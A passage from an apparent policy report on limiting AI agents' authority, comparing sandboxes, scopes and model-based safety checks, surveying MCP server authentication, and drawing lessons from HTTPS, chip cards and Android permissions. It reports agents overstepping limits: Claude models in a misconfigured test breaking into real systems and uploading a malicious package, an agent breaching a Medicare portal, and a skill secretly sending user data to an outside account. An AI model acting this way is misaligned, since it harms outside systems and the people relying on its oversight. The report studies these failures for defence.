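### Whether a model's judgement is a limit

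The automatic check can stop an action from running, not just advise the agent against it. But unlike with a scope or a spending cap, nobody can be certain beforehand what the check will allow. A token without permission to delete files, for example, will always fail to delete them. The check also reduces only the chance of harm, whereas a scope or cap limits how much harm is possible.

In the earlier cost comparison, adding a check that misses 17% of the serious failures would have this effect:

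| Arrangement (invented losses) | Expected loss per task | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|
| Broad access | $5.00 | $5,000 |
| Broad access with the check | $0.85 | $5,000 |
| Limited authority | $0.50 | $500 |
| Limited authority with the check | $0.09 | $500 |

On average, the check does almost as well as the limits, but a firm that could not survive the largest loss would still need the limits. The chance of at least one miss also grows with use. If the check had an independent 17% chance of missing each dangerous action, the chance of at least one in ten getting through would be 84%.

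A check can approve an action even after finding that the user has not authorised it. Codex's check rates both authorisation and risk. In one of the runs with explicit scope, it rated 30 out-of-scope actions low for authorisation and medium for risk, then approved 16 of them. Its explanations usually mentioned that the effects were small or reversible. Those approvals may have been sensible, but a scope would have refused all 30 actions.

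Anthropic's documentation draws a similar distinction. If a user tells the agent not to publish its changes, the check will normally block any attempt. But the instruction exists only in the conversation, and the check can lose it when the software shortens a long session. The documentation therefore advises users who need "a hard guarantee" to add a deny rule, which applies in every mode.

When the automatic check first appeared, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) said he trusted a sandbox with fixed restrictions far more. In August, he accepted that the check was better than constant approval requests, but he pointed to the 11% of dangerous commands it had missed and still wanted to keep agents away from data and tools that could cause harm.

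Giving an agent full access to a developer's account and having a model review its actions is closer to open-ended autonomy with capable supervision than to bounded delegation. In bounded delegation, model review is most useful for handling exceptions to a fixed limit.

Codex works this way, since its check reviews only requests to go beyond the sandbox. OpenAI's *Auto-review* calls this "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant". OpenAI reports that 99.93% of all actions in its internal use went ahead, compared with 99.1% of those that reached the check. If everything inside the sandbox ran, these figures imply that only about 8% of actions needed review. Sandboxing alone cut Claude Code's prompts by 84%, and an automatic check could answer most of the rest.

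When its sandbox is on, Claude Code can also use the automatic check to limit which sites a command can reach. If a command needs the internet, the agent lists the sites to allow, and the check reviews the list together with the command. If the check approves, the software opens those sites for that one command and compares every connection with the list, without calling the model again. The developer does not have to write the list or answer a prompt, and the command cannot connect to any other site.

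## How deployed agents are given authority, and what has gone wrong

OpenAI starts new Codex users with a sandbox, and Anthropic starts most new Claude Code users with an automatic check. Elsewhere, an agent's authority depends on the thousands of people who run tool servers, write applications and install agents on their own computers. Measurements of these systems show that many servers require no credential and that some applications request far more access than they seem to need.

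### Tool servers and their credentials

*A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) counted how many Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers on the public internet require a credential. The study found 28,715 candidates through two search engines that index internet-connected machines, then sent each one the protocol's opening message. Of the 7,973 that replied as working MCP servers, 40.6% let anyone use their tools, 29.0% required a static token or key, and 30.5% used OAuth. OAuth scopes can therefore limit an agent on fewer than a third of these servers.

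The share of open servers overstates the danger, because most of the open servers the researchers sampled were tests or demonstrations with no apparent sensitive data. But public scans also miss servers inside company networks. *A Gateway Architecture for Enterprise MCP Authentication* (2026) describes large firms where any team could set up an MCP server in an afternoon and choose its own security. Some teams used no authentication because their servers were "internal only", others gave every caller the same key, and a few used OAuth. Such a firm has no single place to cut off a departing employee's access. The paper does not report how common each choice was.

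Other counts of OAuth use are much lower. The security researcher Padilla (2026) found in *Exposed by Design* that 91.8% of 414 servers audited in July 2026 lacked OAuth. But the audit excluded servers that demanded a login at first contact, which removed many of those most likely to use OAuth. The 91.8% also includes both servers that accept a key and servers that are open to anyone. *Agent Authenticator* (2026), a proposal for a new way to authenticate agents, cites an analysis of open-source servers in which 8.5% used OAuth and 53% relied on static keys or personal access tokens.

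| Count | Servers examined | No credential needed | Static key or token | OAuth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | 7,973 live public servers | 40.6% | 29.0% | 30.5% |
| Padilla | 414 live public servers that answered without a login | 23% in one scan of 464 | Not given | 8.2% |
| Analysis cited by *Agent Authenticator* | 5,205 open-source servers | 12% | 53% | 8.5% |

Static keys are probably more common among open-source servers because many run on the user's own computer, where MCP calls for a saved key. People sometimes publish these keys by accident. *Agent Authenticator* also cites a survey of public code on GitHub that found 24,008 secrets in MCP settings files, 2,117 of them valid.

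MCP's history may explain some of the missing authorization. According to Zhou and colleagues, the protocol's first version, in November 2024, did not require authentication for remote servers, and the March 2025 revision added OAuth. Developers who built servers between the two versions had no standard method to follow.

Servers with OAuth can also be insecure. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 of them and found at least one flaw in each. Flaws in dynamic registration, the method MCP has since deprecated, affected 96.6% of them. These 119 were probably weaker than average, since the researchers could not test 316 others with strict enterprise access controls.

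All these studies count servers rather than agents or tool calls, so an abandoned demonstration counts as much as a server that thousands of firms use every day. Many public servers are short-lived. Of the 464 that Padilla confirmed in one scan, 193 were gone three days later. If large services are more likely to use OAuth, the share of agents' work that relies on it could be well above 30%.

### How much access applications request

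Even with OAuth, a developer decides which permissions to request. *Lost in Permissions* (Longo, Verna and colleagues, 2026) studies these requests in Microsoft 365, Microsoft's suite of workplace services. It covers third-party applications in general rather than agents, but the developer of an agent that needs a firm's emails or calendars has to choose from the same permissions.

The researchers identified more than 8,000 applications in Microsoft's marketplace. They collected permissions from public listings, applications they installed in a test account, and applications used at a university with more than 35,000 users. Only 1,069 applications had both a usable description and a list of permissions. These requested between 1 and 32 permissions each.

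Applications that do similar jobs can request very different amounts of access. Almost 40% of the AI translation applications requested only one permission, while others with similar functions requested 10 to 20. Some of the extra permissions may support extra features, but a developer can evidently offer a translation product without them.

To find unusual requests, Longo and colleagues sorted the applications into 24 groups by their descriptions and compared each application's requests with those of the rest of its group. Three statistical methods all identified the same 139 applications, or 13%, as unusual. One application that tracks employees' holidays requested permission to change every calendar in the organisation. A desk-booking application requested permission to delete any chat message.

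However, 13% is not the rate of over-privilege. The researchers examined eight flagged applications by hand and reported that six had permissions that seemed excessive or hard to justify, but their descriptions of the individual applications clearly support only four. Two of the other four stood out because they requested unusually narrow permissions, limited to one team or chat. The method also misses excessive permissions that are common among similar applications. For example, some notification tools could read workplace conversations but did not stand out, because many similar tools could too.

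In mid-2025, Microsoft changed its recommended security settings so that an administrator must approve a third-party application before employees can use it. Before that, users could approve applications themselves unless their organisation had opted out. The new default gives the decision to someone with more expertise, but the administrator still has to judge whatever permissions the developer requests.

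Agents can also gain unnecessary authority through skills, which are packages of written instructions, sometimes with code, for doing a particular job. In *SkillScope*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 68,312 skills from public marketplaces and found that 6,590, or 9.6%, led agents to take actions that the user's task did not authorise or require. One skill, meant to record and chart periods of focused work, also contained instructions to collect details of the user's computer and recent commands and send them to an outside Telegram account.

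The researchers then rewrote skills so that the excess actions could run only when a task needed them. This removed 89% of the unnecessary actions in their tests, and the agents could still complete every task. The researchers were evaluating their own design, but the result suggests that much of this extra authority doesn't help the user, so removing it need not make an agent less competitive.

### Why people widen an agent's access

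OpenClaw is the best-known personal agent that runs with broad access. It is free, works on the user's own computer and takes instructions through chat apps such as WhatsApp. Cisco's *openclaw hype risk and my first impression* (2026) describes connecting OpenClaw to Apple's Messages app, which required giving the computer's command line access to the entire disk. The writer compared this to "granting a master key". Cisco sells security products and so benefits from such warnings, but the description of the setup is specific enough for others to check.

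*Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examines why people accept this arrangement. It starts from about 1.1 million Reddit posts and comments that mentioned OpenClaw between 31 January and 26 April 2026. A language model selected first-hand accounts, then labelled what each writer cared about and whether the agent had provided it. The final sample contained 73,093 posts.

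Users mostly gained time. Among posts about time saved or lost, 76% described the user getting what they wanted. Many users valued not having to do a job at all, even when the agent's result was no better than their own. After delegating one job, some gave the agent more access so that it could do others, and one user was arranging a phone number and a debit card for it.

Supervising the agent was much less popular. Only 29% of posts about the effort of watching and managing it described a good experience. One user complained that the computer kept prompting them for permission to do things they had already told the agent to do. Another had to keep a browser window open to approve each step.

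Users responded better to limits they could set once. One user ran OpenClaw on a rented server so it could not reach their files. Another let it prepare messages on its own but required a person to approve anything it sent. People who wrote about risk usually described the access they had granted rather than harm they had suffered.

Reddit users who post about a new agent are probably more enthusiastic and technically skilled than most people, and the same person may have written many of the posts. The study can therefore explain why some users widened access, but it can't be used to estimate what proportion of all users did.

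Most developers surveyed by Salerno and colleagues were more willing to grant access when it had clear boundaries, but the OpenClaw posts suggest that many people will grant access without clear boundaries if that is the quickest way to get a useful agent.

### OpenClaw as a market test

OpenClaw appeared in November 2025, and by August 2026 more than 370,000 people had starred (bookmarked) it on GitHub. OpenClaw's public registry of skills grew from 33,399 listings in March to 65,175 in June, according to *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026).

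This growth came with weak safeguards. *ASTELD* (2026) cites reports that about 500,000 copies of OpenClaw were reachable from the internet in late March, and that attackers could have taken control of more than 15,000 of them through known flaws. OpenClaw's designers intended its control program to be reachable only from the user's own computer. *ASTELD* attributes the exposure to faulty setups, use on rented servers and deliberate choices by users. A Reddit user quoted by Ma and colleagues blamed the default settings, saying these left the control program open to anyone who found its address.

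The skills had little review. Xiong and Zhang found that 85% of those they could read contained signs of powerful actions, such as running commands or using credentials. Many jobs require such actions, and even a web address could count as a sign, so the figure does not show how many skills were over-privileged. Most listings (78%) had neither a star nor a comment, and the registry's three automatic scanners often disagreed. On a small set of skills that two reviewers had judged by hand, the scanners caught between 22% and 61% of those that deserved attention. Users who gave OpenClaw full access to a computer therefore had little help deciding which skills to trust.

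Interest in OpenClaw later fell sharply. According to the Chinese news report *龙虾之父，困在了龙虾里* (Huxiu, 2026), weekly downloads from the software distribution site npm passed 1.5 million in mid-March but were back to their pre-boom level by the end of August. New GitHub stars fell from about 5,900 a day to about 800 a week. Huxiu blames competition from similar agents and Anthropic's decision to stop people from using their Claude subscriptions to run OpenClaw, which doubled their costs. Neither reason suggests that users had decided broad access was too dangerous.

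More restricted versions did follow:

- NanoClaw, an alternative that isolates the agent from the rest of the computer, gained thousands of GitHub stars within weeks, according to TechFirst's *NanoClaw is a new OpenClaw, but safer*.
- NVIDIA released NemoClaw, a version for companies, which UT Austin's *Eight Weeks from Side Project to Enterprise Security Problem* discusses as something IT departments must now learn to govern.
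- The United Nations University ran OpenClaw in a hardened container and built the sign-in system that it lacked. UNU's *from laptop to organization deploying openclaw at scale without forking it* says that each user still gets "a real workspace with real capabilities".
- OpenClaw 2.0, released at the end of August, added stronger sandboxing, permissions based on users' roles, approval controls and better handling of secrets, as Franzen (2026), in *OpenClaw 2.0 is here, ushering in the era of 'multiplayer' AI coding*, reports. By October, OpenClaw's *v2026.10.1* (2026) documentation had pages on identity and roles, on secrets and on writing policies as code.

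OpenClaw's popularity supports the view that competition favours broad access, at least at first. Individuals adopted a powerful agent before its safeguards were ready, even though they would have borne much of any damage. But they were not choosing between equally capable agents with different limits. OpenClaw was early, free and easy to reach from a phone, and any of these advantages could explain its success. Its decline does not show how limits affect popularity either, because it began months before version 2.0 introduced the new controls.

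The restricted versions suggest organisations value limits more than early individual users did. A company has customers' data to protect and employees who come and go, so it needs to know who can use an agent and what it can access. As OpenClaw's developers sought business customers, they built more of these controls into the product. Individuals can now use the same controls without building their own, although many may not turn them on.

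Personal agents remain in demand. Meta's agent Muse, whose developers acknowledge drawing heavily on OpenClaw, gained more than 500,000 users in its first week in September, according to ClawBeat's *Meta's AI agent Muse draws 500,000 users in a week* (2026), a machine-written summary of a report by the technology news site The Decoder. The figure measures interest in the product but not how much authority users gave it.

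### What has gone wrong

One of the open MCP servers that Zhou and colleagues sampled let anyone who connected search more than 5,000 of a company's customer records, including names, phone numbers and addresses. The company had intended the server for internal use but had mistakenly left out authentication. Sandboxing the company's own agent would not have helped, since outsiders could query the server directly.

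Data loss can also result from an agent's own mistake. *Options, Not Clicks* cites a December 2025 report in The Register, a technology news site, that Google's coding tool Antigravity erased a user's entire drive. A sandbox that allowed changes only in the project folder would have confined the loss to that folder. A spending cap or a narrow OAuth token would not have protected the files.

Sandboxes can also fail. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. According to the company's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

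Once the network limit had failed, only the models' judgement could have prevented the break-ins. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their environment was real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no sign that they had tried to hide their actions. A check that compared each action with the request might have approved the break-ins, because the models were carrying out the kind of task they had been given. A second network barrier, run separately from the test software, could have stopped the connections even though the first was misconfigured.

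In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reported that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". Neither the agent's network limits, if it had any, nor the portal's access controls prevented the breach, and the government did not learn of it until September. Limiting an agent's authority reduces the damage it can do, but the owner of an affected system also needs to know about a breach quickly.

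Failures like these can have several causes at once. *Agent Authenticator* analysed five incidents involving coding agents or developers' credentials and identified four recurring weaknesses:

- Programs on the same computer could read the agent's credentials and use them from anywhere.
- Safeguards ran inside the agent, so an attack that took over the agent could disable them.
- Credentials allowed more than the task required and lasted too long.
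- Services could not tell the agent's actions from its user's.

The researchers chose incidents that illustrated different kinds of failure, so their list cannot show which weakness is most common. Public incidents also cannot show how often agents fail, because companies may not notice or disclose some failures, and nobody publishes the number of comparable tasks that agents complete safely. These cases therefore provide no real figure to replace the earlier cost comparison's invented assumption that one task in a thousand goes badly wrong.

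Better incident reporting could eventually supply it. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) surveyed more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society, who ranked ways of improving AI security. They ranked sharing threat and incident information second in importance and permission frameworks for agents third. Information sharing also ranked sixth for cost-effectiveness, while permission frameworks were not in the top six. Some of the paper's authors work for companies that could profit from its recommendations, including one that sells tools for overseeing agents. But shared incident records would let outsiders test such companies' claims by comparing how much damage agents do with and without a given limit.

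## How safer defaults became cheap in web encryption, card payments and phone apps

Many OpenClaw users accepted broad access because it was the quickest way to get a useful agent. Website owners, shops and app developers once chose less safe options for similar reasons. Most websites sent pages unencrypted, American shops read cards' magnetic stripes, and Android users had to grant all of an app's permissions when they installed it. In each case a safer alternative existed for years before it became standard, so the timing of the change gives some evidence of what caused it.

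### Encrypted web pages

HTTPS encrypts the traffic between a browser and a website and lets the browser check that it has reached the right site. The site needs a certificate, a signed file in which an organisation that browsers trust confirms who controls the web address. Netscape introduced HTTPS in the mid-1990s, but two decades later most page loads were still unencrypted.

In *Let's Encrypt*, Aas, Barnes and colleagues (2019) argue that the cost and difficulty of getting certificates held back web encryption. In 2015, the five largest sellers charged an average of $178 for a one-year certificate. Administrators often took over an hour to install one and had to repeat the work when it expired. About 20% of certificates lapsed before anyone renewed them.

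Let's Encrypt, a non-profit service that opened to the public in December 2015, gives certificates away. Software on the website's server requests a certificate and proves that it controls the address, for example by placing a specified file on the site. It then installs the certificate and renews it before it expires. Certificates last only 90 days, partly to push administrators to automate renewal, and just 2.9% of renewals come late. Automation removes almost all the work of renewing short-lived credentials by hand.

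Free certificates had not been enough on their own. StartCom had offered them for non-commercial use since 2011. Aas and colleagues argue that free certificates and automation depend on each other. A service that paid staff to check each request could not afford to give away millions of certificates, and requiring payment would mean involving a person again in an automatic process.

The security researcher Helme found that the encrypted share of Firefox page loads rose by about one percentage point every four months before Let's Encrypt opened, and by about one point a month afterwards. The figures below come from BetaNews' *HTTPS now protects half of all web traffic*, Slashdot's *EFF Applauds 'Massive Change' to HTTPS* and Infosecurity Magazine's *Let’s Encrypt Hits One Billion Certificate Milestone*. The first three figures cover Firefox, and the last is global.

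| Date | Encrypted page loads | Average rise since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| October 2015 | 37.8% | – |
| February 2017 | 52.9% | 0.9 points a month |
| End of 2017 | 66% | 1.3 points a month |
| Early 2020 | 81% | 0.6 points a month |

Browser warnings cannot have started this growth. Firefox and Chrome began warning people about entering passwords and card numbers on unencrypted pages only in early 2017, according to Felt, Barnes and colleagues in *Measuring HTTPS Adoption on the Web*. The warnings may have contributed to the faster rise that year, but the data can't separate their effect from the continued spread of certificates.

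Let's Encrypt also mattered less to web traffic as a whole than the timing suggests. Its certificates protected 0.44% of encrypted connections in the test version of Firefox in March 2017, and still only 3.7% in September 2019. Connections are not the same as page loads, but the gap is too wide for that difference to explain. Most traffic goes to large sites, which usually bought their certificates elsewhere. Felt and colleagues describe other pressures on large sites to encrypt, including public concern about surveillance and a small advantage in Google's search rankings.

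Let's Encrypt mattered much more to small sites. By January 2019 it had certified 58% of the active web addresses that used HTTPS, and most sites that adopted it had not used encryption before. Many of their owners did nothing themselves, because their hosting companies turned on HTTPS for them. Price (2016), in *EFF*, quotes the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, as attributing a sizeable part of that year's growth to large hosting companies that did this for all their customers.

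*HTTPS Adoption in the Longtail* (Mirian, Thompson and colleagues) compared hosting companies across a million popular sites in August 2017. Among sites outside the top 10,000, 80.6% of those on Cloudflare, which provided HTTPS free and switched it on automatically, supported it, compared with 23.8% at GoDaddy, which charged for it on most plans. OVH also switched on HTTPS automatically for new sites, but only 49.2% of its sites in this group had it, about the same as at DigitalOcean, where customers had to set it up themselves. The type of server software made almost no difference, even though Let's Encrypt had a simple installation tool for the two most popular types. A hosting company's decision to set up HTTPS for all its customers apparently did more for adoption than a free tool that each site owner had to find and run.

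Browser makers became stricter as encryption spread. *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025) reports that encryption in Chrome reached 95–99% around 2020 and then levelled off. Since 2022, Chrome users have been able to turn on a warning that appears before they open any unencrypted site. Chrome's developers announced that they would make this setting the default for public sites in October 2026. In a trial, the typical user saw less than one warning a week, and Chrome does not keep repeating the warning for sites that a person visits regularly. The developers could be this strict because almost every site had already adopted encryption. In 2015, when most page loads were unencrypted, the same setting would still have produced far more warnings, and many people would probably have turned it off or changed browsers.

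### Chip cards in the United States

A magnetic stripe holds the same data for every purchase, so a thief who copies it can make a working counterfeit card. A chip produces a new code each time. American banks and shops were slow to adopt chips because each had to pay for equipment that was useless without the other's. The bank that issued a card also usually absorbed counterfeit losses, so a shop that bought a chip terminal mainly saved the bank money.

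On 1 October 2015, the main card networks changed who paid for counterfeit card fraud. If a thief used a counterfeit copy of a chip card at a shop whose terminal read only magnetic stripes, the shop's side now bore the loss. If the shop had a chip terminal but the customer's bank had never issued a chip card, the bank paid. Suppose a chip terminal cost $300 and a shop had $150 of counterfeit fraud a year. Before the change, the terminal saved the shop nothing, and afterwards it paid for itself in two years.

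Visa counted 392,000 American shop locations that accepted chip cards in September 2015 and 3.1 million, or 68% of storefronts, in December 2018. Over roughly that period, counterfeit fraud fell by 76% at shops that had upgraded, though part of that fall may reflect thieves moving to shops that had not upgraded. Petrol stations won repeated extensions because new pumps were expensive, and the rule did not apply to them until April 2021.

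Fraud also moved to places where the chip offered no protection. The Federal Reserve (2018), in *Changes in U.S. Payments Fraud from 2012 to 2016*, estimated that fraud on in-person card payments fell from about $3.7 billion in 2015 to $2.9 billion in 2016, while fraud on remote payments, such as online purchases, rose from about $3.4 billion to $4.6 billion. Total card fraud therefore went up. Online shopping was growing anyway, so the chip did not cause the whole increase in remote fraud. Agents could show a similar pattern if services narrow their OAuth scopes but still accept static keys, because attackers would look for the keys.

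### Permissions on phones

Until 2015, Android showed a list of an app's permissions before installation, and the user had to accept all of them or give up the app. Felt, Ha and colleagues (2012), in *Android Permissions*, found that only 17% of participants paid attention to the list and only 3% of survey respondents could answer three questions about what the permissions meant. Users still objected to some of what apps did. Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues (2015), in *Android Permissions Remystified*, recorded how apps used their permissions on 36 people's phones, then showed the owners examples. Eighty per cent of the owners would have blocked at least one request, and overall, participants wanted to block over a third of the requests.

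Android 6, released in October 2015, required apps to ask permission when they first needed sensitive data, such as the user's location. Users could refuse one permission and keep the app. In a study of 157 Android users, Bonné, Peddinti and colleagues (2017) found that participants refused 16% of these requests. Claude Code's users refused a smaller share of its prompts, although the requests were very different. A phone app usually asks once for each kind of access, in plain words and when the reason is often obvious, while a coding agent may ask for approval of a hundred commands in an afternoon.

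In *A Large Scale Study of User Behavior, Expectations and Engagement with Android Permissions* (2021), Cao, Xia and colleagues followed 1,719 people in ten countries and regions. People were more than twice as likely to refuse a permission request they had not expected, and they refused about half as often when the app gave an explanation. Explanations can help users judge a request, but apps can also use them to talk users into granting it. For that reason, Anthropic's automatic check ignores the agent's explanations.

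At first, developers could avoid the new system by building apps for an older version of Android. Google closed this route in August 2018, when its app store, Google Play, began requiring new apps to support a recent version. Google also restricted access to text messages and call records to apps that needed them for their main function, and reported that the number of apps with this access fell by 98%. Most of those apps evidently did not need it, and the change did not depend on users reading prompts. Android later began withdrawing permissions from apps that people had not opened for several months. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), by contrast, has no standard step for an agent to give a scope back.

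### What the three cases have in common

| Condition | Web encryption | Chip cards | Phone permissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price near zero | Yes, from December 2015 | No, shops bought terminals | Yes for users; developers had to change their apps |
| Automatic setup | Yes, at many hosting companies | Partly, as banks sent out new cards | Partly, as Android supplied the prompts |
| Gatekeeper able to refuse the unsafe option | Browser makers, mostly after adoption was high | Networks kept accepting stripes | Google Play |
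| Losses placed on those who could prevent them | No | Yes | No |

None of the conditions was fully met in all three cases. Shops paid for chip terminals because fraud would otherwise have cost them more, while small websites faced no new liability and adopted encryption because it had become free and automatic. This fits the earlier cost comparison, in which a firm may choose limits because they have become cheaper or because it bears more of the losses. Since all three cases are successes, they cannot show how often safer defaults failed elsewhere under the same conditions.

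In each case, a few organisations made a decision that applied to many others. Mirian and colleagues estimated that if the 20 largest hosting companies for smaller sites had moved all their customers to HTTPS, adoption among those sites would have reached 69%. Persuading the site owners individually would have meant contacting hundreds of thousands of people.

### Who could do the same for agents

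The companies that make agents are in the best position to set defaults. Like the hosting companies, they can turn on a sandbox or an automatic check for every customer at once, as OpenAI and Anthropic have done. They could also act as gatekeepers. For example, a company that runs a directory of MCP servers could refuse to list any that need a password or a key to the whole account. But a strict company risks losing customers to a laxer one. Chrome's developers waited until few sites would trigger a warning. Google Play could impose its rules because most Android developers had no comparable way to reach users, but no agent company has that much power over the services its agents use.

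Standards bodies can make narrow authority easier to implement by giving everyone one method to build. In February 2026, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed a project at NIST to apply existing identity standards to agents. The project would build example systems from commercial products and publish a practice guide, which could spare each firm some of the design work. It would begin with agents inside companies and exclude those from untrusted outside sources. The proposal drew over 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). NIST has published a summary of the responses, but NCCoE's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still lists the project as soliciting comments.

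In NIST's *Back to the Future*, published in August, Fisher and Galluzzo describe habits that the project hopes to replace. People give agents their passwords, developers use long-lived keys because these are the fastest way to get a demonstration working, and agents on a user's computer run with the user's full access. Fisher and Galluzzo also warn about approval fatigue. They write that the "secure path" for consumers must also be the "easy path", or people will keep sharing passwords.

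Several standards address gaps in ordinary OAuth tokens. Rich Authorization Requests let a program request permission for something more specific than a fixed scope, such as one payment of a stated amount. Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession ties a token to a secret key held by the program that requested it, so a thief who copies only the token can't use it. Transaction Tokens, still in development, carry details of the original authorisation from one service to the next so that authority can be narrowed along the way. A firm can use these standards only where the services it depends on support them.

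NIST cannot make private companies follow its guidance, but a government can require it in the systems it buys and runs. Felt and colleagues note that the White House required federal websites to use HTTPS. A similar rule for agents in federal agencies would give suppliers a large customer that insisted on narrow credentials.

Payment networks come closest to holding all the positions. They set technical rules, can refuse a transaction and already decide who pays for fraud. The FIDO Alliance is working on a shared format for mandates, which could let a network repeat the 2015 approach. The network would charge a disputed purchase to the merchant if the merchant accepted an agent's order without checking its mandate, or to the agent's provider if the provider supplied no mandate.

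Insurers could reward limits on agents with lower premiums, but some have moved towards excluding the risk. In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude claims involving generative AI from general liability cover. A firm with such a clause pays for more of the damage its agents cause, which gives it a reason to limit them but no discount for doing so.

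Two laws also move losses towards the companies that build or use AI. California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, stops a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. Other defences remain, and the law doesn't divide the loss between the developer and the user. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. If a defect causes injury, damages property or destroys private data, the manufacturer will have to compensate the individuals affected, even if it wasn't negligent. The directive doesn't cover purely financial losses, such as an unwanted purchase, or a business's lost data.

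Neither law links the loss to the breadth of an agent's authority the way the 2015 rule linked it to a particular kind of terminal. A court might treat broad access as careless, but a firm cannot know in advance which limits would protect it. A rule that linked loss to authority would need good records of what each party allowed and did. According to Kotz's summary of comments to NIST, two industry coalitions asked for durable logs that separate a person's intent from an agent's execution and let others review the limits on delegation.

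### Where the comparison breaks down

Encryption rarely stops a website from working. The page looks the same to visitors, and Aas and colleagues describe the effect on speed as negligible in typical applications. A hosting company could therefore turn on HTTPS for millions of sites with little risk of losing customers. But a narrow permission can make an agent fail at its job, as CaMeL's fixed plans did on many maintenance tasks. An agent company that turned on such strict limits for every customer would get complaints the same day.

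Let's Encrypt could also automate its decision because a computer can check whether an applicant controls a web address. But whether an agent needs access to a folder depends on a plan it may not have made yet. Booth and colleagues ask how to establish least privilege for an agent "when its required actions might not be fully predictable when deployed", but leave the question open. Software can issue a narrow token in milliseconds, but someone or something still has to decide what the token should allow.

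Phone apps are a closer match to agents, since refusing a permission can disable a feature. But an app has a fairly stable purpose, so Google could judge that a torch app doesn't need to read text messages and apply that judgement to every copy. A general-purpose agent may need the user's messages for one job but not the next, so a store that reviewed it once would have to allow access for both.

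Narrow delegation is also harder to verify. A browser can detect whether a connection is encrypted, and a card network can detect whether a terminal read a chip, but a service that receives a valid token for a whole account can't determine whether the task required that much access unless it also has information about the task, as in PAuth. A browser-style warning about "excessive access" would often be wrong, and users would learn to ignore it.

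Some limits on agents avoid most of these problems because the right setting barely depends on the task. Almost no job requires a token that works at the wrong service, a credential that lasts for months when software can renew it, or permission for a command to rewrite the agent's own security settings. Companies could make these limits universal, much as hosting companies did with HTTPS. Choosing which files, websites and operations a particular job needs is still closer to installing certificates before 2015, when an administrator spent an hour setting up each one by hand.
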